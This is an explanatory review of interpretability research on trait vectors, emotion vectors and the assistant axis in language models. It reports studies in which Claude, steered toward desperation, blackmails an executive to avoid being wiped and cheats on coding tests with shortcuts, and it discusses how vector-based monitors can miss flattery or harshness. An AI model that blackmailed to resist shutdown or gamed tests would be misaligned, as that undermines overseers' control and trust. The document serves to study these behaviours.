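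Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied base models, which don't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description. They then had GPT-4o label the answers used to build their vectors. They sorted the evil answers by four motives from psychology: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the service of an ideal, and attacks on people who have challenged the speaker. The last two were rare throughout. For sycophancy, they looked for indirectness (failing to confront a problematic view), acceptance of a false premise, and emotional validation, which was rare.

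Bing's chatbot turned on testers who contradicted it, which looks most like an attack on a challenger, and GPT-4o validated its users' doubts and anger. A vector built from answers that contain little of either behaviour may respond weakly to these breakdowns, even though its label seems to fit. The labels come from base models and one set of prompts, so vectors for the same traits in a chatbot could reflect a different mix of behaviours.

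The wording of the prompts had less effect on whether a vector worked at all. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate evil vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories, then tested each on all three. The average evil score was 1.6 out of 100 without steering, and the vectors raised it by 9.9 to 12.8 points. A vector from one kind of text usually worked on the others.

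### Traits during pre-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues mainly wanted to find out when trait vectors first appear. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 published copies of OLMo 3 7B, saved at different points in its pre-training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, although humour remained weak to the end. Vectors from these early copies could still steer the finished chat model. The result supports Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects from characters the model has already learned.

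The vectors changed considerably during pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end, yet they steered the same trait, so a modest cosine similarity does not prove that two vectors represent different things. The content of the answers also changed, with harm for pleasure becoming more common early on and indirect sycophancy declining. In a second model, Apertus 8B, harm for pleasure again became more common, but indirect sycophancy did not decline. Early evil vectors had almost no effect on the finished Apertus chat model.

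In a two-dimensional plot, the vectors for evil and impoliteness followed parallel paths over OLMo's pre-training. This suggests that the two traits are linked, but a two-dimensional plot of a space with thousands of dimensions is rough evidence.

### Traits that resist, and traits in pairs

Some traits hardly respond to steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It scored each trait from 0 to 100, without steering and at the strongest setting. The paper calls a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if it started low and stayed there, or if the model would not produce the answers needed to build a vector.

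| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3 8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, and no vector for evil |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (carrying out tasks) | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits are mostly desirable in an assistant, such as empathy, patience and resourcefulness. The traits that rose most were exaggerated or undesirable, including hallucination and enmeshment (becoming over-involved with a patient) in Qwen, and sycophancy and excessive validation in gpt-oss-20b. This pattern is partly due to the scale, because a trait that starts at 95 cannot rise by more than 5. The models also differed on the general traits. Qwen could be pushed towards most of them, whereas gpt-oss-20b either already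 showed them or was hard to push towards them, so a set of trait monitors that works in one model may have gaps in another.

Zeng and colleagues then steered Qwen with two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. In 64 pairs both traits remained strong, in 67 one suppressed the other, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below their levels when steered alone. All 40 came from the 120 pairs in which both traits were steerable.

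Many pairs of undesirable traits interfered with each other when their vectors were added together. This is some evidence that the directions are distinct, since adding two vectors with the same direction should usually strengthen both traits. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers added both vectors at full strength and did not compare the results with random vectors of the same size. Adding any two large vectors might damage the text enough to lower both scores. Natural traits appear without an added vector, which may be why they never failed together with the trait they were paired with.

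gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no evil answers to average into a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be less ethical. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6 out of 100 at the best layer, with wide variation between answers. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a model lacks such a direction. The steered model still refused in some cases, where its step-by-step reasoning described the answer as becoming harmful and returned to its safety rules.

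## Emotion vectors as another possible common factor

Sydney's declarations of love, Gemini's self-reproach and GPT-4o's flattery all sound emotional, so breakdowns might share an emotional factor whether or not the model has left its assistant character. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and steered the model with some of them.

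They conclude that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its internal representation of an emotion makes it behave more like a person in that state might. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares even this limited claim with research on humans and finds only partial support for it. The vectors change Claude's output, but they don't reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as human emotions do. Still, the effect on output is what matters for explaining breakdowns.

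### From short stories to emotion vectors

The researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. A story about desperation might instead describe a man who refreshes his bank account every hour and takes his headphones to a pawn shop. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions:

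desperate vector = average activation in the desperate stories − average activation across all 171 emotions

Some vectors also responded to features of the text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half the variance. They then removed each emotion vector's component along those directions. Their main findings also held without this step.

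The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When the researchers edited a user's message about taking Tylenol for pain, raising the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the projection on the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user claimed to feel great.

The method makes it hard to compare emotion vectors with the assistant axis. Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories have in common. Suppose desperate stories average (5, 1) in a toy model, calm stories average (1, 1) and the default assistant averages (3, 6). The stories' overall average is (3, 1), so the emotion vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both kinds of story differ from the assistant by five on the second number, but neither vector includes that difference. The method also removes the main directions of the neutral dialogues, which were conversations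 with an AI assistant, so it may remove part of the assistant axis. Sofroniew and colleagues report no comparison with that axis. If a future comparison found little overlap, the extraction method might be partly responsible.

### Valence and arousal

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The vector for fear lies close to the one for anxiety, while those for joy and sadness point in partly opposite directions. Principal component analysis of the 171 vectors gave a first component that accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Psychologists call this dimension valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The second component accounts for 15 per cent and roughly follows arousal, or intensity. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and the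 second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

The layout didn't surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who expect that a much simpler model of word meanings would give a similar one. The two components leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "hostile" fell in a cluster of angry emotions and "loving" in one with compassion and gratitude. "Infatuated" fell in a third, labelled "Despair and Shame", with "desperate", "self-critical" and "worthless", perhaps because the infatuated characters in the stories were mostly pining. By this grouping, Sydney's infatuation would be closer to Gemini's self-reproach than to GPT-4o's warmth, though a different number of clusters might separate infatuation from self-reproach.

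Valence is still the obvious emotion-based alternative to the assistant axis, because a single number covers many emotions. It also predicts which activities Claude says it prefers. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as collaborating with a human or helping to defraud the elderly, and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (correlation 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

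### Desperation, calm and misconduct

If valence explained misconduct too, pleasant emotions should reduce it and unpleasant ones should increase it. The researchers tested this in two settings. In one, Claude plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns that the company will wipe it in seven minutes and that the only executive who can stop this is having an affair. In the other, the model gets programming tasks that it can't complete honestly. For one task, it must write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The test lists follow a regular pattern, so the model can pass with a shortcut that would give wrong answers on other lists.

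Steering strength is measured against the average length of an activation at the same layer. A strength of 0.05 therefore adds a vector 5 per cent as long as a typical activation, and even this small push had large effects:

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs that cheat on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |
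| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |

The pattern held across seven programming tasks. When the researchers raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent. The same change to the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence doesn't explain the effects of other emotions. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025. Beyond that, blackmail fell because Alex exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and Alex then showed few moral reservations. Arousal doesn't explain the results either, because adding calm and removing nervousness should both lower arousal, yet adding calm reduced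 blackmail.

Without steering, the projection on "desperate" rose as Claude failed the list task, was high when Claude considered the shortcut, and fell after the tests passed. A chatbot that gives up on a coding project after repeated failures might show a similar rise. But Claude cheated rather than berating itself, and in the steered example the researchers describe, the text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from calm did affect the text, producing outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The "desperate" vector can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone, while the problem with Gemini was its tone.

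The blackmail results come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Desperation can cause misconduct in this model under pressure designed by researchers, but no one has shown that it caused a breakdown in a chatbot the public was using.

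### Flattery and harshness at opposite ends

Valence better distinguishes sycophancy from harshness. The researchers gave Claude messages from users with implausible beliefs and scored its answers for sycophancy and needless harshness. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. Steering away from them reduced sycophancy but increased harshness. Steering towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, but its effect on sycophancy varied with the steering strength.

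In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Claude normally replies that people remember coincidences and forget misses, suggests a way to test the belief, and acknowledges the user's fear. Steering it towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1 made it call the paintings "a profound gift" and tell the user to paint with intention. Steering it away from "loving" at the same strength made it reject the belief more bluntly. Steering it away from "calm" at that strength made it swear at the user, tell them they were psychotic and order them to see a psychiatrist.

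If flattery and harshness lie at opposite ends of one direction, an alarm set for only one end will miss one of them. A one-sided alarm on any other direction, including the assistant axis, will also miss at least one. Suppose the assistant axis has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "loving". A flattering reply that moves 5 units towards "loving" raises the projection on the assistant axis by 1.5, and a harsh reply that moves 5 units the other way lowers it by 1.5. An alarm for low values would detect the harsh reply, but the flattering one would look more assistant-like than usual. With a cosine of −0.3 the alarm would detect the flattery and miss the harshness, and with a cosine of 0 it would miss both.

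The arithmetic holds only if flattery and harshness differ only along "loving", which is unlikely. When a model studied by Lu and colleagues came to endorse a delusion, its projection on the assistant axis fell. Either the warmth direction pointed away from the assistant end of the axis in that model, or endorsing the delusion involved some further change. Steering away from "loving" can produce harshness, but harshness in ordinary use may come from anger or fear instead.

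Steering with emotion vectors can have the same problem as monitoring them. Steering towards calm eliminated blackmail in the scenario above, but it made Claude more sycophantic in the other test. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a balance of emotions, or training models so that sycophancy no longer depends on emotion. A monitor for "loving" would similarly need both an upper and a lower limit.

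The link between calm and flattery may not hold in other models. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) fitted separate directions for valence and arousal in open models. Raising arousal increased sycophancy on three benchmarks and lowering it reduced sycophancy, whereas in Claude sycophancy increased with calm, a low-arousal emotion. The two studies used different directions and tests, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a limit set on calm or arousal in Claude may not work in other models.

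### Where training leaves the assistant

The assistant axis and valence could be nearly the same direction if training made the assistant more cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's base model with the post-trained one at the last token before a reply. After post-training, the measurements rose most for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell most for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90).

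The researchers describe this as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal, but "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" also rose, as did "distressed" and "anxious". Training mostly strengthened inward emotions and weakened outward ones, whether pleasant or unpleasant. Becoming the assistant therefore did not simply move Claude towards pleasant emotions. A monitor that treated every unpleasant reading as a departure from the assistant would misjudge a model that training had made gloomier.

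This comparison can't show how valence relates to the assistant axis, because it contrasts a model before and after post-training, not the assistant with other characters. It would be more informative to compute the cosine similarity between the assistant axis and a valence direction in one open model. The valence direction could be obtained as in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which applies the usual subtraction to short first-person passages about pleasant and unpleasant states.

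Emotion vectors also exist in models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, using vectors for calm, hostile, happy and desperate. The measured emotion moved in the expected direction every time, but at similar steering strengths it moved by less than 20 in one Llama model and by 7,591 in one Gemma model. The paper attributes most of this variation to differences in how each model's activations are spread out, so a raw threshold from one model can't be applied to another. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examines valence and arousal in a model without post-training. However, the large effects of desperation and calm on misconduct come from a single model, whose weights Anthropic has not released.

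### Emotions by the token

Emotion vectors in Claude track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write. When Claude read the executive's plea to keep his affair secret, the projection on "desperate" rose because he was desperate. It rose again when Claude reasoned about its own situation. Nearly the same directions represent the emotion of whoever is speaking, whether or not that is the Assistant. A separate set, almost at right angles to these, represents the emotion of the other party in the conversation.

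The researchers also looked for a lasting mood in Claude. They trained a classifier on conversations and stories in which a character had a known emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of text, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. Claude might still store a mood in a form that this method can't detect, or retrieve one from earlier text when needed.

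A chatbot that writes despairingly for an hour may therefore be repeatedly reconstructing the emotion from the failures and apologies already in the conversation, rather than carrying it inside the model from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the assistant axis depends mostly on the latest message, which is consistent with this explanation, although they measured a different direction in different models.

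Averaging a projection over a whole reply, as Lu and colleagues did for the assistant axis, can hide changes within the reply. When a user told Claude that their late grandfather was flickering the lights, the projection on "loving" was high in the sympathetic opening and fell as Claude explained that brains are good at finding patterns. If a reply has a projection of 6 for 20 tokens and 0 for the other 180, its average is 0.6, the same as for a reply that is slightly warm throughout. The average would hide this brief rise even if the model endorsed a delusion in those 20 tokens.

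Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, with 50 runs of each, the versions that led to more blackmail also had higher average projections on "desperate" during the replies. Projections on the emotion vectors at the last token before Claude's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm before the user sees any of the reply.

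Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning. These signals change from token to token, so tracking spikes suits them better than taking an average. But a spike would also occur when a user asked for a story about a desperate man. Conversely, a calm reply can produce no spike even when the exchange is hostile. When users insulted Claude, the "angry" vector stayed low during its composed answers, while a vector extracted from dialogues where a speaker conceals anger became active. Steering with such concealment vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, so the researchers interpret them as representing the act of deflecting an emotion, and not as hidden anger.

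## How far trait directions overlap with the assistant axis

The three accounts of chatbot breakdowns disagree about how much of the movement inside a model lies along the assistant axis. Suppose researchers average a model's activations over its replies during a breakdown, then subtract the average over its normal replies to similar messages. The result is the breakdown's displacement, an arrow from the model's usual position to the position it reached. Any such arrow splits into a part along the axis and a residual at right angles to it:

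displacement = a · v + r

Here v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, a is the displacement's projection onto v, and r is the residual. Since v points towards the assistant, a is negative when the model moves away from it. The squared cosine similarity between the displacement and v is the share of the displacement's squared length that lies along the axis.

| Account | Projection on the axis (a) | Residuals (r) of different breakdowns |
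|---|---|---|
| One shared movement | Negative every time | Close to zero |
| Separate directions | Close to zero | Large, with different directions |
| Shared movement plus a specific one | Negative every time | Large, with different directions |

The measurements could fit none of these rows. If the residuals were large but pointed in the same direction, the breakdowns would share something the axis does not capture, such as an emotional factor.

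Two breakdowns can share a movement away from the assistant even when their displacements have a cosine of 0 with each other. This happens in the invented two-number model from the opening section, which fits the mixed account. The hostile reply's displacement was (−4, 0) and the self-reproachful reply's was (0, −3), so the two are at right angles. Both have a projection of −2.4 on the assistant axis, which accounts for 36 per cent of the first displacement's squared length and 64 per cent of the second's. Their residuals, (−2.56, 1.92) and (1.44, −1.08), point in opposite directions.

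Most published cosines compare the assistant axis with trait vectors, not with the shift in a model's activations during an actual breakdown. A trait vector can stand in for that shift only if the activations move along it when the model breaks down.

### Two traits with a cosine of −0.4

Suppose, in another invented example, that a hostility vector and a despair vector each have a length of 1 and a cosine of −0.4 with the assistant axis. Squaring −0.4 gives 0.16, so 16 per cent of each vector's squared length lies on the axis and 84 per cent lies in its residual. If c is the cosine between the two residuals, the cosine between the traits is:

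(−0.4 × −0.4) + 0.84 × c = 0.16 + 0.84c

If the residuals are unrelated, c is 0 and the traits have a cosine of 0.16. If researchers measured a cosine of 0.6 instead, c would be about 0.52, and most of the overlap would come from something other than the axis. For the axis alone to produce a cosine of 0.6, each trait would need a cosine of about −0.77 with it.

With overlap this small, pushing back along the axis corrects even less than it did in the opening example. If a reply moves 10 units along the hostility vector, its projection on the axis falls by 4. Pushing it back 4 units along the axis lowers its projection on the hostility vector only to 8.4.

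### How the baseline creates overlap

A trait vector is a difference between two averages, and the choice of which average to subtract can itself create overlap. Suppose a model moves 3 units away from its default along the assistant axis whenever it plays any part, and another 3 units in a direction unique to the trait. If researchers subtract the default assistant's average, the trait vector includes both movements. Any two trait vectors then have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and about −0.71 with the assistant axis, even if the traits have nothing in common except that the model was playing a part.

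Subtracting answers in which the model acts out the opposite trait largely removes this shared movement, because the model is playing a part in both sets of answers. Some of it remains when the assistant already shows the opposite trait by default. If the evil answers lie 3 units from the default along the shared direction and the decent answers lie 1 unit from it, 2 units remain in the vector.

Scores in *PERSONA* suggest which traits have this problem. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 out of 100 for calm and 13.0 for nervous, so a nervous vector probably compares an unusual state with one close to the default. The model scored 45.4 for outgoing and 30.5 for solitary. Neither is as close to the default as calm is, so the movement they share should cancel better.

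In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) contrasted texts instead of prompts. They used texts labelled as high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They took the activation at the last token of each text, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged activations over the whole answer.

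| Source | Vectors | What the researchers subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Individual traits | Answers showing the opposite of the trait |
| Lu and colleagues | 240 traits | Answers written under prompts to suppress the trait |
| Lu and colleagues | Roles, before the search for main directions | The average of all the role vectors |
| *PERSONA* | Ten personality traits, in opposing pairs | Answers written under prompts to suppress the trait |
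| Bhandari and colleagues | Five personality traits | Texts labelled as low in the trait |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotions | The average across all the emotions |
| *Many Are My Names* | One direction from assistant to role-play | The default assistant's activations |

None of the trait studies in the table subtracted the default assistant from every trait, so their method alone doesn't produce any overlap they find with the assistant axis. The direction in *Many Are My Names* does include the movement away from the assistant, because it is meant to measure that movement.

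Comparing averages without subtracting a baseline inflates cosines further. The averages (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98, although they differ from their mean, (10, 0), in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues report a cosine above 0.99 between each role's vectors in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B. If they compared raw averages, much of that similarity may come from what all activations in the model share. They also subtracted the average role and found cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions' three main directions, which is better evidence that post-training left the arrangement of roles mostly intact.

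Topic can also create false differences. Lu and colleagues examined 18,777 ordinary chat answers and found that the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations. They think the rest mostly reflects content and grammar. If a hostile reply is about the model's own nature and the normal reply it is compared with is about spreadsheets, the residual will mostly reflect the change of subject.

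### The dimensions of roles and traits

The single-movement account would be more plausible if characters differed along only one direction. Lu and colleagues' principal component analysis of the role vectors shows how many directions are needed to describe these differences. Its components are at right angles to each other and ordered by how much variance each accounts for. The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits.

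| Model | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small. If the 240 trait vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, reaching 70 per cent of the variance would take about 167 components. Characters and traits therefore share a lot of structure, but a single scale does not fully describe them, because the numbers are still greater than one and the 70 per cent threshold leaves out almost a third of the variance.

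This shared structure changes what counts as a large cosine. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, so 0.4 would be unusually large for them. But if 70 per cent of each trait vector's squared length lay in the same four dimensions, two traits picked at random would typically have a cosine of about ±0.35. A cosine of −0.4 between the assistant axis and evil would then not indicate a special connection unless it stood out from the values for other traits.

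The main role component is nearly the same in all three models. It runs from characters such as a bard, a trickster or a ghost to evaluators, analysts and consultants. Since directions can't be compared across models, Lu and colleagues listed each role's cosine with the component in each model and correlated the lists between models. Every correlation was above 0.92.

The next components are less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates swarms and hives from teenagers and procrastinators (the two models' components correlate at 0.89), but Gemma's runs from informal to systematic characters and correlates with the others below 0.61. The third component has a correlation of only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost none with Gemma. In Qwen it runs from caregivers and counsellors to saboteurs and spies, so it might help distinguish an affectionate breakdown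 from a hostile one. Llama's runs from passionate to robotic characters, and Gemma's from solitary to sociable ones. A monitor that used the third component to identify the kind of breakdown could therefore work in Qwen but not in Gemma.

The trait components agree better between models than the character components do, with no correlation below 0.70 among the first three. Directions that distinguish traits may therefore carry over between models more reliably than directions that distinguish characters. However, Lu and colleagues interpreted both by reading lists of words and did not test each component by steering.

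The default assistant is near an extreme on only one of the top ten role components. On a scale running between the two most extreme roles, it lies 3 per cent of the way in from one end on the main component, and 27 to 50 per cent of the way in from the nearest end on the other nine. A character can hardly be more assistant-like than the default, so a lower limit makes sense for the main component. A model can move either way along the other components, so a monitor for these would need an upper limit too.

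Part of the main component may reflect how fully the model played its character. Lu and colleagues analysed full and partial role-play together, so one character could contribute two vectors. In partial role-play, the model still identified as an AI, which would place that vector closer to the default, whatever the character.

### Traits near hostility, servility and despair

Lu and colleagues calculated the cosine between the assistant axis and each of the 240 trait vectors and plotted the results for Qwen. They describe transparent, grounded and flexible as traits at the assistant end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic as traits at the other end. None of these closely matches hostility, servility or despair.

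The lists of traits at the ends of each trait component are the next best guide, but only a rough one, because a component isn't the same as the axis. Lu and colleagues report only that the cosine between the main role component and the assistant axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer. At 0.71, about half of the component's squared length lies off the axis. They give no cosine between the main trait component and the axis. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, nevertheless treat the main role component and the axis as one direction.

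Hostility seems to involve more than one component. Llama's main trait component runs from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter, so bad-tempered hostility probably lies away from the assistant on that component. The corresponding end in Qwen includes temperamental and manic. But the colder traits, callous and cynical, are on Qwen's third component, at the opposite end from traits such as empathetic and forgiving. A furious reply and a contemptuous one could therefore have different residuals, even though a user might call both hostile.

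The traits closest to servility don't clearly point away from the assistant. "Supportive" is at the assistant-like end of Llama's main component, while "accommodating" is at one end of the third component in Gemma and Qwen. Components are perpendicular, so moving only along the third wouldn't change the projection on the main one. But these traits are desirable in moderation, and a vector for outright flattery could point in a different direction. In another list, the traits least similar to Gemma's default assistant included "romantic", "poetic" and "petty". A declaration of love may therefore move the model further from the assistant than ordinary agreeableness does.

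Despair is the hardest to place on the assistant axis. "Calm" is at the assistant-like end of the main component in Gemma and Qwen, which suggests that panic lies away from the assistant. But in Qwen that end also includes "solemn" and "serious", and "pensive" is the trait most similar to the model's default. A quiet, gloomy reply might therefore stay close to the assistant when a frantic one would not. This is a guess based on related traits, because the traits named as extremes include nothing like "worthless" or "hopeless".

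### Overlap between the traits themselves

If undesirable traits go together because they all depart from the assistant, their vectors should overlap, and removing the assistant axis should eliminate most of that overlap. In *PERSONA*, the nervous and careless vectors have a positive cosine. The model was normally calm and dependable, so both traits probably lie away from the assistant. The axis accounts for the whole overlap only if the product of the two vectors' cosines with the axis equals their cosine with each other. If the product is smaller, the vectors are still similar after the axis is removed. *PERSONA* suggests that text about anxious people often mentions poor attention or coordination, which would link the two traits independently of the assistant.

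The paper describes its ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, but the vectors for opposing traits, such as nervous and calm, have strongly negative cosines. This is expected when the answers that suppress nervousness are calm. The ten vectors are therefore closer to five lines, each with opposing traits at its two ends.

Its steering results are better evidence that some traits can move separately. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors together raised both extraversion and agreeableness on an adapted personality questionnaire. Adding the outgoing vector while subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. But these are ordinary personality traits, and the tests did not involve hostility or despair in a long conversation.

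Bhandari and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the Big Five traits occupy a shared space with few dimensions. They kept the main components of their five trait vectors and report that these retained over 95 per cent of the variation. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so any five vectors fit exactly into four dimensions, however unrelated they are. The 95 per cent figure is therefore evidence of overlap only if they kept fewer than four components, and it would be strong evidence if they kept two. Lu and colleagues' analysis doesn't have this weakness, because they compressed 240 traits into a handful of components.

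Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model's character depends on its position along several trait directions. They also note that the directions found in earlier work aren't at right angles and shift together during fine-tuning. This fits the mixed account, but isn't independent confirmation of it, because much of their evidence comes from the studies already described.

### Many features that lead away from the assistant

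A movement away from the assistant can have several parts. *Many Are My Names* looked for these parts in Gemma 3 4B with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large learned set. Here the set had about 65,000 features per layer.

The researchers collected 42,500 short outputs in which the model answered as its default assistant, played a character (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a talking dog) or wrote stories. The prompts covered 25 emotions, because they expected emotional exchanges to bring out differences between speakers. They kept features that were often active, differed between the three settings and did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered the model with each remaining feature and had a language model judge the results, which left 108 features at layer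 9 of 34, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

Ninety-two of these features made the text more vivid and literary. For 11 of them, subtracting the feature also brought back the assistant's manner, often with comments on how the assistant would play the part. The researchers measured this effect along their direction from assistant to role-play, and all 11 features moved the model towards the characters when added and towards the assistant when subtracted.

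Steering with a feature that overlaps with that direction automatically moves the model along it, so the researchers steered with 40 random features, estimated how much movement a given cosine produces, and subtracted that amount. At the layer where each of the 11 features had its strongest effect, the remaining movement was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among the random features. For five of the six features at layer 9, the effect peaked at layer 20. Later layers had turned a push in one direction into movement along another, and the cosine alone would not have predicted how much.

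Two of the layer 9 features seem to belong to what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of describing how it would play one. One feature was active in 7.7 per cent of the default assistant's outputs and over 90 per cent of each role-played character's. The other was active in 4.3 per cent of the assistant's outputs and nearly all of the janitor's, the robot's and the dog's, but only 45 per cent of the teacher's, whose manner was closest to the assistant's.

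This second feature can become active without any request for role-play. It was active in 23 per cent of the assistant's replies to one group of messages expressing stress and 16.2 per cent of its replies to one group expressing anger. Some of these replies were theatrical or included stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma switched into this mode at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B shifted into it over several turns. The researchers suggest that the mode may be related to drift along the assistant axis and may worsen Gemma's emotional instability, but they did not show that it causes either.

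The pattern looks like a more detailed version of the mixed account. Role-played characters share the immersive features, and each also has features for its own tone and subject, such as "gritty" for the janitor and "childlike" for the dog. The four characters shared fewer of the selected features in the deeper layer (34 at layer 9 but 12 at layer 22), so the overlap researchers find between characters or traits may depend on the layer they choose.

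Yet the characters also kept much of the assistant's behaviour. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of outputs from the assistant and from every character. A model can therefore move far from its default and still keep this tendency, which could matter for flattery.

The evidence on breakdowns is indirect, since all four characters were harmless and each output was only 50 tokens long. The interpretation of each feature also depends partly on a judge model, although human annotators agreed with most of its decisions. A large random push doesn't explain the results, because none of the 50 random directions tested at each layer produced the features' assistant-like effects.

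### Why a low cosine does not prove separate mechanisms

A cosine compares two directions at one layer, but a mechanism runs through many layers. Two directions could be at right angles in layer 9 and still lead to the same movement by layer 20. In *Many Are My Names*, the features affected later layers more than their cosines implied. Izawa and colleagues found that the same few attention heads contribute to several traits, which also suggests that traits with different directions may share a mechanism, since one component can write different directions into the activations.

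Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a model may use most of the same circuits for different characters, with a few directions controlling how it uses those circuits. They cite an experiment in which one direction tracked how strongly a model preferred a task. When the model acted as its default assistant, values along this direction were high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it played an evil character, they were high for phishing. If this is typical, hostility and flattery could use many of the same circuits even when their trait vectors hardly overlap.

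Extraction errors also lower cosines. Suppose two teams measure the same direction, and each gets a vector with a cosine of 0.7 with the true one. If their errors are unrelated, the two vectors will have a cosine of only 0.49 with each other. Yoo and colleagues' repeated extractions show that the assistant axis is stable in Qwen, but a trait vector built from a few hundred answers may be less stable. Researchers can check this by splitting the answers in half and extracting a vector from each half.

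Sparse autoencoders often split one concept between several features. *Many Are My Names* assumes two or three features per concept when setting its filters. Eleven features that lead away from the assistant may therefore represent fewer than 11 separate causes.

Steering can test whether a model has to move along the assistant axis to become hostile, which cosines can't show. Researchers could remove the axis from a hostility vector and steer with the remainder. If the model still became hostile while its projections on the axis in later layers stayed normal, hostility would not require that movement. If those projections fell, later layers would be linking the remainder to the axis, even though the cosine between them was exactly 0 at the layer where the researchers intervened.

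## Hostility and declarations of love

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, quarrelled with some testers and declared its love to another. Because the same system did both, it is a natural test of whether different breakdowns share a movement away from the assistant. Outside researchers can't examine its activations, so the evidence consists of what people reported at the time and later experiments on similar behaviour in other models.

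### What Sydney did in February 2023

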